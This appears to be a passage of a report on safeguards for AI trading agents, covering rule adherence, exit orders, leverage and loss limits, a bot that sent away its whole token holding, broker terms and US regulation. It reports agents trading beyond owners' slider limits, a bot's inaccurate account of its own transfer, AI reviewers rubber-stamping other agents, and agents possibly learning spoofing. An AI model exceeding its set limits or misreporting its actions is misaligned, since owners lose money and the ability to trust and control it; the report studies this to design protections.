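Agents in DX Research Group's perpetual-futures fleet did not change their position sizes when told to state how far the price was from liquidation. Barton and colleagues report that the agents followed this instruction in only 45% of the turns in which they opened a position.

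The instruction requires the agent to describe a risk but doesn't specify how much risk to take. When owners in the same fleet wrote down a leverage figure, agents usually kept close to it. Wang's cash rule also gives a figure, which the agent can compare with the cash share shown in its prompt. Shopping agents also obeyed a dollar limit better than the word "cheapest". A written rule seems to work best when it sets a number for something the agent itself decides and can see in its data.

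An agent can occasionally break even a good written rule. Suppose it follows a rule in 99.9% of its decisions, and lapses are independent. If it decides once a week, it has a 5% chance of breaking the rule at least once in a year. If it decides every five minutes, it has a 25% chance of breaking the rule at least once each day. For a rule about cash, this hardly matters, because the agent can correct the mistake at its next decision. But a single order that risks the whole account could lose all of it, so software should enforce that limit.

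### Written strategy against settings

In both DX fleets, an owner's written strategy sometimes conflicted with her sliders. In the memecoin tournament, the sliders had more influence. Some owners chose the lowest trading frequency but wrote that the agent must trade. Their agents traded in 3.95% of turns, compared with 1.51% for the comparison group and 16.8% for agents at the highest setting. In the perpetual-futures fleet, agents routinely traded far more often than the slider allowed because they followed the written strategy instead.

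Barton and colleagues conclude that the operator has to choose deliberately whether the sliders or the written instructions prevail, because owners treat the sliders as commitments. For limits, a sensible choice is to apply whichever is stricter. If the slider allows eight trades a day, an instruction to make two should lower the limit, but an instruction to trade constantly shouldn't raise it.

In the tournament, 87 owners used only the settings and never the chat. Of these, 41% made a profit, compared with 16.2% of all vaults. The group is small, and its members chose not to use the chat, so they may also have differed in other ways, such as trading less and paying fewer fees.

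### Orders with a built-in exit

Software can also determine when to sell. Suppose an agent buys at $100 and the software immediately places one order to sell at $98 and another to sell at $104. Whichever order fills first closes the position and cancels the other. Traders call this pair of orders a bracket, here with a 2% stop and a 4% target.

Barton and colleagues compared this bracket with the agents' own exits on the same positions. The bracket improved results by an average of 39 basis points per position, with an interval from 21.3 to 56.5. About 60% of the gain came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation, which improved by an average of 717 basis points. The other positions improved by an average of 16.6 basis points.

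The fleet would still have lost money with even the best of the 16 exit rules the researchers tried. That rule lost 9.5 basis points per position, close to the 11 that an agent pays in fees to open and close one. This is about the result to expect from agents without skill. When prices move at random, neither a bracket nor a rule of selling at a 1% gain or a 60% loss earns anything on average before fees, and no other exit rule can do better.

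The bracket's 39-point gain must therefore come from bad timing in the agents' own exits, or from prices that tended to move against their positions in those weeks. Most of the agents' bets were on rising prices, so in a falling market any rule that closed positions early would have helped. The gain could be smaller in another period. It could also be smaller with real money, because stops in the simulated accounts sold at exactly their set price.

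### A bot that gave away its tokens

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Its goal was to turn this into $1 million. Pash wrote in a post quoted by HODL FM that he had "told him make no mistakes". According to ForkLog, strangers then created a memecoin named after the bot and gave the bot 5% of the supply.

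Two days later, someone on X asked the bot for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus. The bot meant to send 52,439 of its memecoins but sent about 52.4 million, its entire holding, as Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports. It then posted that it had tried to give a beggar four dollars and "accidentally sent him my entire holdings". The post-mortem ruled out a deliberate attack and attributed the error to a crash that had reset the bot's session, according to Edge & Node's *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For*.

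Estimates of the loss range from the bot's own figure of $250,000 to $441,000 in SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Both are paper values, and the recipient could sell the tokens for only about $40,000 before buyers ran out.

The loss came out of the bot's wallet, and there is no sign that anyone reversed the transfer. The tokens had been a gift, so Pash lost a windfall rather than the money he had put in. The memecoin's price rose over 30% as the story spread, and Edge & Node leaves open whether the incident was a marketing stunt. Either way, the wallet had no hard limit on the size of a transfer, and the instruction to "make no mistakes" did not create one.

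### A safer order path

Suppose an agent managing a $10,000 account orders a $5,000 position in a cryptocurrency, putting up $1,000 as collateral. Software can check the order in several ways before it reaches the exchange.

A position limit caps how much of the account can go into one asset, so that a single mistake can't use up the account. It should cover transfers as well as trades. It also has to count what the agent already holds, because a limit of $500 per order doesn't stop an agent from placing 20 such orders. A position limit also prevents large bets that the owner would want. In Wang's test, the 25% limit per stock changed returns by −8.1 points, with an interval from −20.0 to 0.0. That limit was in the prompt, but one in software would block the same purchases.

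The next check is leverage. If σ is the asset's daily volatility, the software could set

leverage = 10% / σ, but never more than 5

At a volatility of 1.5%, the agent may use the full five times leverage. At 3.4% it may use 2.9 times, and at 8.6% only 1.2 times, so its $1,000 would support a position of about $1,160 instead of $5,000. This stops the fleet from habitually using five times leverage in every market. It also reduces profits whenever the agent is right. A volatility estimate from a calm day allows full leverage just before a sudden jump, though setting a minimum for σ would help. Barton and colleagues recommend scaling leverage in the order tool but don't report a test of it. They found that wider stops in the most volatile quarter of cases made results 68.9 basis points worse, so giving volatile assets a wider stop is not a good substitute.

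The purchase and its protective order should go to the exchange as one instruction, to be accepted or rejected as a whole. DXRG's fleet placed the two separately, and in one 48-hour period an error left 24 of 35 new positions without protection. The software should also confirm that the protective order exists. In one of the company's tests, 14.9% of the agents' calls to their tools failed even though the connection reported success.

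A stop often sells just before a recovery. At 3.4% daily volatility, a price that has just fallen 2% has about a 55% chance of returning to the purchase price within 24 hours. The owner will often feel that the stop sold too early, although the price was about as likely to fall another 2%. In Wang's runs, the 8% stop-loss made the agent's choice of stocks worse by 5.8 points. A stop also doesn't guarantee the sale price. If the price drops straight from $99 to $90, a stop at $98 sells at about $90.

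Stops limit the loss on each position but not the number of losing positions. With five times leverage, a position closed by a 2% stop loses $100 of the $1,000 put up, plus $5.50 in fees. An agent that loses this way 24 times in a day loses about a quarter of the account without breaking any limit on single positions. A daily loss limit of 5% would stop the agent after the fifth loss, but it can also lock the agent out before prices recover. A hedge fund that closed its positions on the Thursday of the August 2007 crisis would have missed the recovery in this way. Blocking new positions while leaving existing ones open, with their stops in place, reduces that risk but allows further losses.

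The software could ask the owner to approve any order above a set amount, such as $2,000. This would catch rare large mistakes and still let the agent make small trades by itself. But if the owner takes an hour to answer, the price of an asset with 3.4% daily volatility will typically have moved by about 0.7%. Sales that reduce risk should therefore go through without waiting for approval.

Asking for approval too often wears the owner out. Barton and colleagues tested a small language model that reads finished orders and flags the riskiest 10%. It caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a method that used ordinary market and account figures. But it raised about 640 flags, and eight in nine were false alarms. Flagging every momentum position at the highest frequency setting would have caught 128 liquidations with about 700 flags. That comparison is biased toward the simple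 rule, because the researchers identified this group by looking at the same liquidations.

Replacing the owner with another AI agent as reviewer may not help much. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) cites research in which language models reviewing other agents' work tended to endorse it, particularly when both used the same underlying model. Adding reviewers sped up agreement among the agents without making it more accurate.

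Finally, the software should log the data and prompt behind each order, the agent's reply, the model version, and the settings at the time. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists similar records among the practices that FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, describes for AI systems. A log doesn't prevent losses by itself, and it stores private account data that someone has to protect. But it lets an analyst replay a decision without an inside tip, or with the funds listed in a different order. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute because it can be wrong. If Lobstar Wilde's memecoins were worth $250,000, the 52,439 it was trying to send were worth about $250, not the four dollars given in its explanation.

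### What brokers' contracts say

A brokerage customer whose agent makes a costly mistake will probably bear the loss too. Under Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, all investment decisions by a connected agent count as the customer's, including trades she didn't confirm because she had told the agent not to ask. Robinhood also warns that agents' trading strategies can move quickly and may be hard to stop in real time.

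Other brokers have similar terms, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). Public makes customers solely responsible for deciding whether a strategy suits them and for checking their instructions before they activate an agent. Webull provides its tools "as is" and requires customers to verify each order and monitor their positions, according to a separate Finder comparison.

Insurance doesn't cover an agent's trading losses. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a brokerage firm fails and assets are missing. It doesn't cover a fall in a stock's price or a trade that the customer didn't intend.

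The separate account is probably the most useful protection in Robinhood's arrangement. If the agent can only buy shares there and can't borrow, it can't lose more than the customer deposited. The agent can still read the positions, balances and order history in all her other Robinhood accounts, so the separate account protects her money more than her privacy. According to Finder, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instructions with what the agent did, which may establish what went wrong but doesn't change who bears the loss.

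### When a professional uses the agent

The position is different when an investor hires a registered investment adviser who uses an agent. The adviser has legal duties to the client that a contract can't simply remove.

For example, in a case that did not involve AI, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with Snowden Capital Advisors on 30 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *The SEC Still Reads the Fine Print*, the SEC found that the firm had failed to fully disclose conflicts of interest, such as a markup that its affiliated broker earned when clients borrowed. The firm's contracts with ordinary clients also broadly limited its liability, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or violations of the law. The SEC considered this misleading, even though another clause said that clients kept their legal rights.

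The SEC relied on a provision that requires only negligence, so it didn't have to show that anyone meant to deceive. The firm agreed to pay about $265,000 in disgorgement and interest and a $100,000 penalty, without admitting the findings. An adviser that copied a broker's "you assume all risk" into its client contracts could face the same objection. But if the adviser's agent followed a reasonable strategy and lost money, a client would still have a hard time recovering the losses.

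Advisers have little AI-specific guidance to rely on. In October, the head of the SEC's investment management division told them not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" and said that guidance might come too late and cover too little (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*).

### What American regulators have decided

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have required brokers and advisers using predictive analytics to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest. If a broker's software put the broker's own expensive fund at the top of an agent's list, the broker might have had to change the list, not just disclose the conflict.

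The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025. Its *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the SEC doesn't intend to issue a final rule. Any new attempt would have to start the process again, according to Stinson's *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisers, Funds and Broker-Dealers*. Older duties still apply, including the duty to disclose conflicts, which the SEC enforced against Snowden.

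FINRA has described the risks of agents without writing new rules for them. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, or make decisions that are hard to trace. He also warns that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors. Training an agent on profit or the Sharpe ratio carries this risk. Ruppert says the existing rules still apply when member firms use AI. Those rules clearly cover a broker's own agent, but it is less clear what a broker owes a customer who connects an outside one.

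In June 2026, members of Congress led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to the SEC's chairman to ask about the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves, and whether existing law is sufficient (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They requested an answer by 31 July.

*Agents at the Gate* (2026), a LexBlog article by lawyers from Husch Blackwell, explains that an agent that recommends or makes trades for a retail customer may be giving investment advice in the legal sense. But it isn't obvious whether the adviser would then be the developer, the platform that deployed the agent, or the firm that licensed it to customers. The lawyers expect the SEC to decide this case by case, possibly with years of litigation.

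Unlawful trades are a further problem because many of the rules depend on intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades against it. If an agent learns by trial and error that such orders are profitable, there may be no person who intended them. The lawyers write that the US futures regulator has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but that it is unclear how those cases apply to an agent that follows its own logic.

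### Someone who builds her own agent

A person who writes her own agent and connects it to her account has the fewest other people to hold responsible for its losses, because she chose the model, wrote the instructions and authorised the trading. Robinhood told Adoni for *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (2026) that customers are "solely responsible" for how agents are built and what they do. Adoni thinks future regulation is unlikely to put all the blame on the trader, and mentions possible "Know Your Agent" rules that would require brokers to check the agents that connect to them.

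An investor's contract with her broker determines how they divide a loss, but it doesn't bind a regulator investigating an unlawful trade. Unless she kept the agent's prompts and settings, she may find it hard to show that she neither intended nor encouraged the trade.

If she lets friends use the agent with their own money, she could be the developer, the platform and possibly the adviser, and might owe them duties she did not have when she was trading only her own money.
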